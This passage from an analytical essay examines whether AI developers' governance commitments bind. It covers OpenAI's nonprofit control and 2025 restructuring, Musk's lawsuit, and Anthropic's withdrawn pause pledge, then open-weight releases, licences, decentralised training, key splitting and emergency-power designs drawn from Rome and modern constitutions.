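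The last people able to hold a nonprofit to its commitments are usually its directors and the state attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Humanity therefore relies on the elected attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

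These officials own no shares in OpenAI, which makes them better enforcers than its investors, but they still have some interest in its success. The agreement California eventually signed begins with praise for the jobs and economic activity OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition is that the company's headquarters stay there.

### From donations to investors

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation promised that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The last two words let the directors decide when openness applied. Elon Musk, a co-founder, contributed $38 million in the first years. At the 2026 trial, Altman said part of the reason for starting OpenAI was a belief that no one person should control artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically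 valuable work.

According to *Amoral Drift*, OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly because it let them control the development of AI without a duty to maximise profit. They gave up the prospect of profit in 2015, but they didn't hand control to outsiders.

By 2019 OpenAI needed investors, so it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, with several safeguards. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. The partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised to exclude investors from commercial licences for AGI.

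Formally, the nonprofit board kept all its authority. But employees moved from the nonprofit to its new for-profit arm and received shares in its future profits, and Microsoft became both a major investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computers. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested another $10 billion. The board now supervised people who would lose a great deal of money if it put the mission ahead of growth.

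### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had prepared for the dismissal with a 52-page memo. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in 2025, he confirmed that he sent it only to the independent directors and kept it from Altman.

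The staff responded by threatening to resign in large numbers and join Microsoft. Investors had financial leverage. *Amoral Drift* recounts that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing down OpenAI's equity to zero. Employees who held most of their wealth in those shares could have lost it because of the board's decision.

Microsoft promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and the board reinstated Altman a few days after dismissing him, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). According to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony, Microsoft had done the legal work within 24 hours for a subsidiary that could take in Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and much of the staff. Nadella also said he had feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's company xAI, or starting a new company,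 Courthouse News reports.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. Without it, hundreds of researchers would have had to find jobs separately, and few employers could have given them enough computers to continue their work. Microsoft, in turn, could replace OpenAI only if the researchers joined it. Neither the staff nor Microsoft needed a vote on the nonprofit's board, which had no shareholders to answer to.

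Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman, including Toner, then left the board. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella acknowledged opposing Diane Greene as a candidate for the new board because she had been a Google executive. Microsoft had no legal right to choose the nonprofit's directors, but its chief executive was consulting with Altman about who they should be.

The episode is strong evidence that suppliers can overturn a legally valid decision, but weaker evidence about why they do it. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. That is also how the board reasons in the invented example, and it requires no interest in money. *Amoral Drift* concedes that outsiders may never fully understand what happened and offers its account of drift as speculation.

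The board may also have lost because it prepared badly. Nadella called its conduct "amateur city" and said he couldn't get clear answers about its reasons. A board that had explained itself to the staff, chosen a successor they respected and spoken to Microsoft beforehand might have won. But each step would have meant seeking consent from people whose consent the documents didn't require.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

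OpenAI next proposed a change to its formal structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of serious misconceptions about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

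By then OpenAI had changed its plan. After what Delaware calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, OpenAI said the business would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would keep control.

Investors still strongly influenced the timetable. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI risked losing a $20 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank if it failed to restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. The attorneys general could insist on conditions because OpenAI needed them not to object and needed an answer soon.

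The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and that of current and former employees and other investors at 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that lets it acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. All holders now own ordinary stock that grows in proportion to the company's value, so investors' profits are no longer capped. Under the accompanying deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply them, according to Fortune (2025).

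The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, sets out this right and the other conditions in detail. Delaware's conditions are largely the same.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
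|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider investors' interests | Directors still judge what the mission requires |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | The Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
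| Separate membership | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Supervision | California receives 21 days' notice of major changes, regular meetings, and experts at the Foundation's expense | The agreement gives California no express veto |

On safety and security, these terms are stricter than the usual law for public benefit corporations, because OpenAI's directors can't defend a risky release by saying they balanced the public's interests against investors'. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

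The amendment rule is less reassuring because the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. California would have at least 21 days to study the proposal, and could then argue in a San Francisco court that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission. It would have to persuade a judge quickly that the directors' decision was bad for the charity they are responsible for.

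### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would advance the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap prevents deadlock between the boards by making it unlikely that one will check the other. The Foundation's directors are supposed to dismiss the company's directors if they neglect the mission, but the two groups are mostly the same people.

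In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two finance executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, according to its announcement. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano joined the safety committee and, according to the Foundation, will only observe the company's board. With his appointment, OpenAI met California's requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

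Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only the Foundation, and they would need the support of four of the other nine to win a vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also points to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders hold personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The critics have a clear position, but the board overlap they count is on the public record.

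The Foundation has few resources of its own to oversee the company. Inside Philanthropy found that by mid-2026 the Foundation still had no executive director. A safety committee of part-time directors has to rely heavily on the company's employees to find out what the company is doing. The committee can order employees to halt a release, but the order would come too late if they didn't warn the committee in time.

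The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in November 2023, but that attempt failed, so it hardly weakens his conclusion. Quiet influence would also be difficult for outsiders to see. For example, a committee might persuade engineers to delay a model without ever issuing an order.

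### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board, and undo the for-profit structure. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' early communications had created a charitable trust and whether the later restructuring had violated it.

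A charitable trust is an obligation to use property for a charitable purpose. If Musk's donations had created one, the founders would not have been free to change what the money was for. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that the donations came without conditions. The question was arguable because, according to Lawfare, courts in California and Delaware may consider an organisation's public statements when deciding whether it has followed its articles.

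The court never ruled on the merits of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing.

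The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its founding promise, or that the promise was never binding. But it shows a weakness of lawsuits as a remedy for gradual change. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit still controlled everything. By 2024 the change was much plainer, but the court found that it was too late to sue. A developer that gives up its commitments in small steps may never take a step that is both serious enough to justify a lawsuit and recent enough to allow one.

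Musk, the claimant, also had a rival business, xAI. OpenAI argued that he sued because he had failed to win control of the company. People without such a motive can rarely afford a case like this, and the public, whom OpenAI promised to benefit, generally has no right to bring one.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

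The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had few other sources of the capital it needed. Altman then ruled out a listing that year, citing the work required on safety and alignment as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

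Safety may not fully explain the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had expected. The company also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A listing would bring in new investors who can't appoint directors but can refuse to buy shares when the company next issues them.

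### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI's history can also support the view that law works. In 2024 the company wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and large investors were waiting for a new structure. Two state officials objected, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint every director. California Attorney General Bonta said the state had obtained concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their purpose and that safety comes first (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't withdraw from it alone as it could from a promise on its website.

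The law constrained OpenAI more effectively in 2025 than in 2023, largely because of what OpenAI needed at the time. In 2023 the board needed its staff to return to work within days, and no court could have ordered them to. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general to let a transaction through, and because only they could give that consent, OpenAI in effect depended on them as it did on its suppliers.

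This fits the dependence view, but no outcome could prove that view wrong if the winner of every dispute is afterwards counted as the party on whom the company depended. Testing the view requires predicting the winner in advance. For OpenAI, it predicts that the Foundation will not use its formal powers to stop a highly profitable product when staff and investors together oppose doing so, or will soon retreat if it tries. If a safety committee halted such a release and its decision lasted, that would be good evidence against the view.

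The attorneys general slowed the shift of power away from the nonprofit but did not reverse it. The nonprofit still appoints the directors, but investors' profits are no longer capped, most of the nonprofit's directors help run the business, and the nonprofit's wealth now rises with the company's share price. After a listing, California will still have a right to notice and can still complain to a court, but OpenAI will no longer be waiting for the state's permission to complete the deal.

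### Anthropic's promise to pause

California could at least sue over OpenAI's restructuring, but Anthropic's promise to pause had no comparable enforcer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and outsiders had no contract or charter provision they could use to enforce the promise.

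Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

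The argument is partly right, because a developer that pauses loses much more when rivals continue, and the pause may achieve little if they soon build the same thing. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that they might not stop. It made the promise when a pause seemed remote, and withdrew it as its models grew more powerful and it had more to lose by pausing. Kydland and Prescott described this pattern. A promise to pause if named competitors did the same would have been easier to keep, though it would have left the decision partly to them.

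Anthropic's researchers were best placed to punish the change, since they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff had. But OpenAI's staff wanted to continue the same work under the same leader, and Microsoft could offer them that. Researchers who want a company to stop have no such alternative, because joining a competitor would only help that competitor move faster.

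## The view that only giving up the capacity to control binds: open weights and shared keys

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had always been able to keep training. Anthropic's other safeguards, and OpenAI's, leave the companies similar ways out, so some people conclude that a promise can be relied on only once whoever made it can no longer break it.

The main attraction of giving up the ability to retake control is that outsiders no longer have to estimate how likely and how severe punishment for breaking a promise would be, or guess how future directors will behave in a crisis. If the developer can't retake control, neither can a new chief executive or a company that buys the developer.

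Losing the ability to control a system also protects a developer from pressure to take back control, because nobody gains by threatening a developer that can't comply. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could push the board to reinstate Altman because the board still had the power to do so.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which take up about 408 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. A user with such machines can disconnect them from the internet and keep running the model, so Meta cannot switch it off.

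NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers who publish weights can't withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. A website can delete the file, but people who have downloaded it can share it in other ways. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Supporters of open weights concede in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

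Publishing a model's weights binds the developer only once strangers have copies. A developer that took the weights down minutes after posting them might still recover control, but for a popular model it would probably be too late within hours.

### Licences that keep conditions

A developer that can't recall its weights can still legally restrict what people do with them. If it releases them under a permissive licence, it gives up most of that power too. The common Apache licence, for example, lets anyone use, change and sell the material, and its copyright permission is irrevocable for people who follow its few terms.

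Meta keeps more control through its new licence for Muse Spark Open. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying a fee, but *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) lists several conditions. A company that sells access to the model and has passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Meta. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence bars military and critical infrastructure uses. Meta's earlier licence for Llama 4, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union, but not from end users of products built on them. Under other licences, a user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the weights and may have to delete them.

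Such conditions mainly bind people and companies that the developer can find and sue. A hobbyist running the model at home can ignore them with little risk, but a large hosting company can't. Few people own the necessary machines, so most users will reach a model of this size through hosting companies, and Meta keeps some control over the largest of these companies by requiring a separate agreement. A permissive licence is therefore a much stronger commitment than a conditional one, even though the developer can't recall the weights in either case.

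### What the developer keeps after a release

Running a released model is cheap. A day after the release, the price tracker *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) showed five hosting companies each charging $1.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $4.25 per million it writes. At those prices, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $2.10. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

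Training a successor costs far more. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That figure excludes the experiments before the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. For 2025, Epoch AI gives a projected total of about $9 billion. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* also puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

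A release therefore gives outsiders a model they can afford to use but very few could afford to replace. The falling price of AI performance worsens their position, because better models soon overtake a fixed set of weights. But Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the work for a fraction of the original cost. How much outsiders learn depends on whether the developer also publishes its data and methods, which the weights alone don't reveal.

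The Marin project publishes nearly everything, including its code, experiments and training logs, so anyone can inspect or copy its work. But continuing that work at its current scale still takes a donor. In September 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the computing power came from a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and his wife Lori.

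Control of distribution is concentrated as well. Most developers share weights through the platform Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion, and Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's computers. This is an ordinary promise, which Nvidia could later break. Existing copies of models would survive a change of policy, but new developers would find it harder to reach users.

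Developers also keep their names and the loyalty that comes with them. If Meta and a group of volunteers each published a successor to Muse Spark Open, most users would probably treat Meta's as the real one.

### Developers that stopped releasing their best models

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and withheld those of GPT-3 a year later. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was proprietary when it was released in April 2026.

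Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. Six weeks later it published the weights of a model based on the older version 1.2, but kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance.

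None of these decisions took a model away from anyone who had downloaded it, so the commitment held for the models already released. But it gave no assurance to people whose plans depended on Meta's next model being open. One would also expect this pattern if developers take irrevocability seriously, because a company that can never take back a release has good reason to release only models it is willing to lose control of, which will usually be ones it has already surpassed.

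### Training spread over many owners

If a developer keeps the next model, outsiders need a way to train one themselves. Several groups now train models over the internet, using computers with many different owners. By a common estimate, a training run takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, a model from March 2026, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The figures for the other two internet runs below use the same rule.

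| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Grok 4, a frontier model (2025) | – | – | About 1,000 times the largest internet runs of 2025 |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call their run the largest of its kind by both size and computing. The computing claim is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a range for earlier runs of up to 6 × 10²³. The comparison with Grok 4 also comes from Epoch AI, which found that internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch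 up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely within the decade.

The main obstacle is assembling enough computers. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, was at its peak a large enough network to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's machines, about $30 billion, could match today's frontier. Epoch AI separately estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the owners of the rest have their own uses for it.

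Spreading the computers across many owners also doesn't give those owners a say in every decision. In the Covenant run, anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join and leave freely, and each participant held a complete copy of the model. But a program called a validator scored each participant's work and determined which contributions counted, so whoever sets the scoring rules has a large influence over what the model learns. Lidin and colleagues published the finished weights under the Apache licence, which left the organisers little control over that model, though they could still control the design of the next run.

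*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research divided its model differently, cutting Pluralis-8B into seven stages and giving each participant only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware, trained it at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data centre. According to the paper, no single party ever possesses the full weights, so no participant can take the model. No single participant can shut it down either, because several machines hold each stage, but all the holders of one stage could stop it by leaving together.

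Pluralis still had considerable power over the run. It ran the Authorizer, a single program that controlled which machines could join and which stage each would hold, and it hosted the services that saved the model's progress. Someone who can collect saved copies of all seven stages can presumably reassemble the model. The method is promising as a form of shared control, but it has been tested only on a model much smaller than those at the frontier.

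### Splitting a key among several holders

Cryptography offers a more exact way to share control. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. When the key is split among five people and any three can recover it, the method works because three points determine a parabola and two do not.

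Suppose the key is the number 7. The owner picks a random parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five holders receive the values of f at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three can combine their numbers to find f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can fit a parabola through their points for any value of f(0), so they can't tell which value is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which makes this strictly true.

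Three holders who collude can use the key against the wishes of the other two, who may never find out. If two holders die or lose their shares, the remaining three can still use the key, but only if they all agree. If a third holder dies or loses their share, nobody can use the key again.

The right threshold depends on whether holders are more likely to give in to the founder's pressure or to lose their shares of the key. In a hypothetical case, five people hold shares, any three of which unlock the key, and each person independently has a 20% chance of giving in. The chance that at least three give in is about 6%, compared with 20% for a single trustee. If each holder also has an independent 20% chance of vanishing, the chance of losing the key for good is about 6% as well. Requiring four holders instead of three lowers the first risk to less than 1% but raises the second to 26%.

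This all assumes that the holders decide independently. If the five holders work for the founder and would give in together, the chance of a breach returns to 20%, whatever the threshold. Independence is also why Schelling's buyer was safer with many bets than with one, and the buyer would have gained nothing by placing them all with members of one family.

Key splitting works badly for the weights themselves. A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five institutions, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and its operator may then be able to copy them. The developer would also have to delete its own unencrypted copies, and outsiders can't verify that it has.

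The method suits occasional decisions much better. Machines could refuse any update to a model unless three of five holders had signed it, each with a separate key, so that nobody ever held enough keys to approve an update alone. This would take real control from the developer if someone else owned the machines, but a developer that owned them could replace the program that checks the signatures.

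### Destroyed upgrade keys and timers

Blockchain developers can go further and destroy the power to change a system. A smart contract's code normally can't change once it is on the blockchain, so developers who want to fix mistakes later put a forwarding contract in front, which sends users to the current version. Whoever has the upgrade key can change where it sends them. To give up that power, the developers assign it to an address for which nobody has a key, or delete the upgrade function. Anyone can then confirm in the public record that the power is gone, whereas an AI developer that says it has deleted its last copy of a model can offer no comparable proof.

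Checking whether founders have given up control of a contract takes care, because even one with no upgrade key may rely on prices, websites or other contracts that they control. Users can still abandon the unchangeable code and split off under new rules. Any programming mistake in the contract also becomes permanent.

A timer is a compromise between keeping an upgrade key and destroying it. The developers can still change the code, but they must announce the change and wait, perhaps for seven days, before it takes effect. People who object can withdraw their money during the wait. In terms of the earlier inequality, the timer makes punishment for a breach more likely, because others learn of the breach before it happens.

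A delay protects only those who can leave before it ends. Moving digital money takes minutes, but a hospital that has built its records system around one AI model might need a year to replace it, so a week's warning would help little. The delay also applies to urgent repairs, so developers who discover a flaw must either publish the fix and wait while attackers study it, or keep a way around the timer, which means outsiders have to trust them again.

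### When a release proves dangerous

The main objection to irrevocable commitments is that they rule out correcting a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers can't recall open-weight models and that users can bypass built-in safeguards, for example by training the model further. If users discover a year after release that a model can help design a biological weapon, its developer can warn people and publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to keep the dangerous one can. Spreading training over many owners adds to the problem because it takes training out of large data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as a convenient point of control for governments because they are few and easy to detect.

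Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that leaving a handful of companies in charge is dangerous too. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, and AI researchers need access to powerful systems to do the same. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons rather than openness at all costs.

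This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that release must be irrevocable, because independent researchers could study a model that someone can still withdraw. The argument for publishing weights has to be that any such arrangement leaves a gatekeeper who might abuse the position. That concern is serious, and how much it should count depends on how dangerous the model is.

Another reply is that closed models aren't secure either. NTIA notes that users can get around some of closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded requests or further training through the developer's own service, but adds that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards. The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness for all users at once, so closed models do better on this point.

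A more practical answer is to test models before release and delay the most worrying ones. Meta ran Muse Spark as a closed service for six months before publishing weights, gave the open version extra safety training, and reported that it met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. The delay lets a developer see how people misuse a model while it can still intervene. The extra training is less useful, since others can undo it. Outside checks before release would matter more for open weights than for any other kind of model, yet *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the American government's voluntary review apparently excludes them. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that both firms urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse.

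These replies justify releasing models whose worst uses people already understand and can withstand, but they don't justify giving up the power to withdraw a model whose abilities surprise even its developer. The commitment is therefore easiest to defend for the models that matter least to the balance of power.

A developer can irrevocably give up exclusive control of a finished model by publishing the weights, and legal control by choosing a permissive licence. It can give up the power to change a running system if others own the machines and nobody, or only a sufficiently independent group, has the upgrade key. It can't destroy its staff's knowledge of how to build the next model. It could give someone else its computers, its name or the power to choose its directors, but the recipient could use them or hand them back, so those transfers still depend on the law and on how much each party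 needs the other.

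## The view that a limited emergency power should be kept

Unless a developer has published its model's weights, someone, such as the engineers who maintain the servers or the company that owns them, can usually still intervene if the model proves dangerous. Supporters of a limited emergency power expect these people to intervene in a bad enough crisis even if the rules forbid it, so they would rather agree in advance on who may intervene, what actions are allowed and when the intervention must end.

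Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses on Livy* that republics should keep such a power. If a republic's ordinary procedures are too slow for a crisis, it must either follow them and perish or break them to survive. Once people have seen someone break the rules for a good reason, others can use the same excuse for a bad one. An unlawful rescue also has no agreed end or terms for what the rescuer must hand back, and people who owe the rescuer their safety may be reluctant to ask.

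A lawful power can also reduce the temptation to break a promise. In the crisis where a developer would gain G = 40 by retaking control and expects to lose p × L = 9, suppose that 32 of the 40 comes from stopping the harm and 8 from keeping control afterwards. If somebody can stop the harm lawfully, breaking the promise gains the developer only 8, which is less than 9, so it keeps its promise even though the penalty is unchanged. If 20 of the 40 came from keeping control, the developer would still break its promise. A time limit may also raise p, because outsiders can agree more easily that a power has expired than that an intervention was unjustified.

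### The Roman dictatorship

The classic model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected each year, shared supreme power and could veto each other, which risked deadlock in war. In an emergency, one of them could name a dictator, usually at the senate's request. No other official could veto the dictator's decisions, but the office lasted six months at most. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, counts 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, at least 12 of them while Hannibal's army was in Italy.

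Later theorists praised the dictatorship's time limit and the separation between the consul who named a dictator and the person who received the power. Machiavelli added that a dictator could not take authority away from the senate or the people, or replace the city's old institutions with new ones.

This account makes Roman law look stronger than it was. Van den Berge, following the legal historian Marc de Wilde, argues that informal restraints controlled dictators more than legal ones did. After 202 BC the Romans stopped using the office for 120 years, probably because their wars had moved too far away to threaten the city. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war. According to *Kriisihallinnon poliittinen teoria*, a Finnish study of crisis government, his appointment had no time limit and gave him the task of making laws and changing the constitution. Caesar later became dictator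 for life.

Machiavelli thought the dictatorship had done Rome good, and he blamed its later abuse on Sulla's and Caesar's ambition and their loyal armies. He may be right, but that would mean the limits on the office held only while nobody strong enough to break them wanted to. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a loyal army is a staff willing to keep running the model on the company's own machines.

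### Making each extension harder

The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino compared ancient and modern emergency powers in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). They regard emergency power as conservative in that its purpose is to end a threat and restore the previous legal order, so whoever holds it should make no permanent law. In systems modelled on Rome, the constitution provides a separate set of powers for emergencies. In what they call the legislative model, parliament instead passes ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary powers, monitors their use and decides whether to extend them.

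Established democracies mostly use the legislative model, but its temporary statutes can easily stay in force after the crisis ends. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency for 12 days, kept renewing it for about two years, and wrote some of its powers into ordinary law when the state of emergency ended.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone in an emergency only until the legislature had time to meet and consider the matter, about a week if it was already in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every further two-month extension 80%. In a legislature of 100 members, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the 60% vote, 31 at the 70% vote and 21 at any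 later vote.

Under this scheme, an emergency ends unless its supporters keep winning votes to extend it, and each vote requires more support from their opponents. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators voting on an extension don't depend on the government for information. But a real danger can outlast agreement about it, and a minority of 21% could then end powers the country still needs or demand concessions for its votes. The scheme also does little to restrain a government whose supporters hold more than 80% of the seats, and the same would be true of a developer that chose most members of an oversight body.

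### The choices in an emergency clause

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in *State of Emergency* (2024) by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, describes how countries have set up these powers. About 90% of constitutions now contain emergency provisions. Together with the schemes above, their survey suggests six choices that anyone writing such a clause has to make:

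- Who may declare an emergency, and on what grounds. In 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions gave this power to the head of state, up from 59% in 1950. The permitted grounds have also become broader.
- Whether the people who declare it may also use the powers. Many constitutions leave both to the executive, though 56% require someone other than the declarer to approve the declaration.
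- What the holders of the power may do. Some constitutions list each measure, while others grant "all powers necessary". About 69% allow governments to suspend rights.
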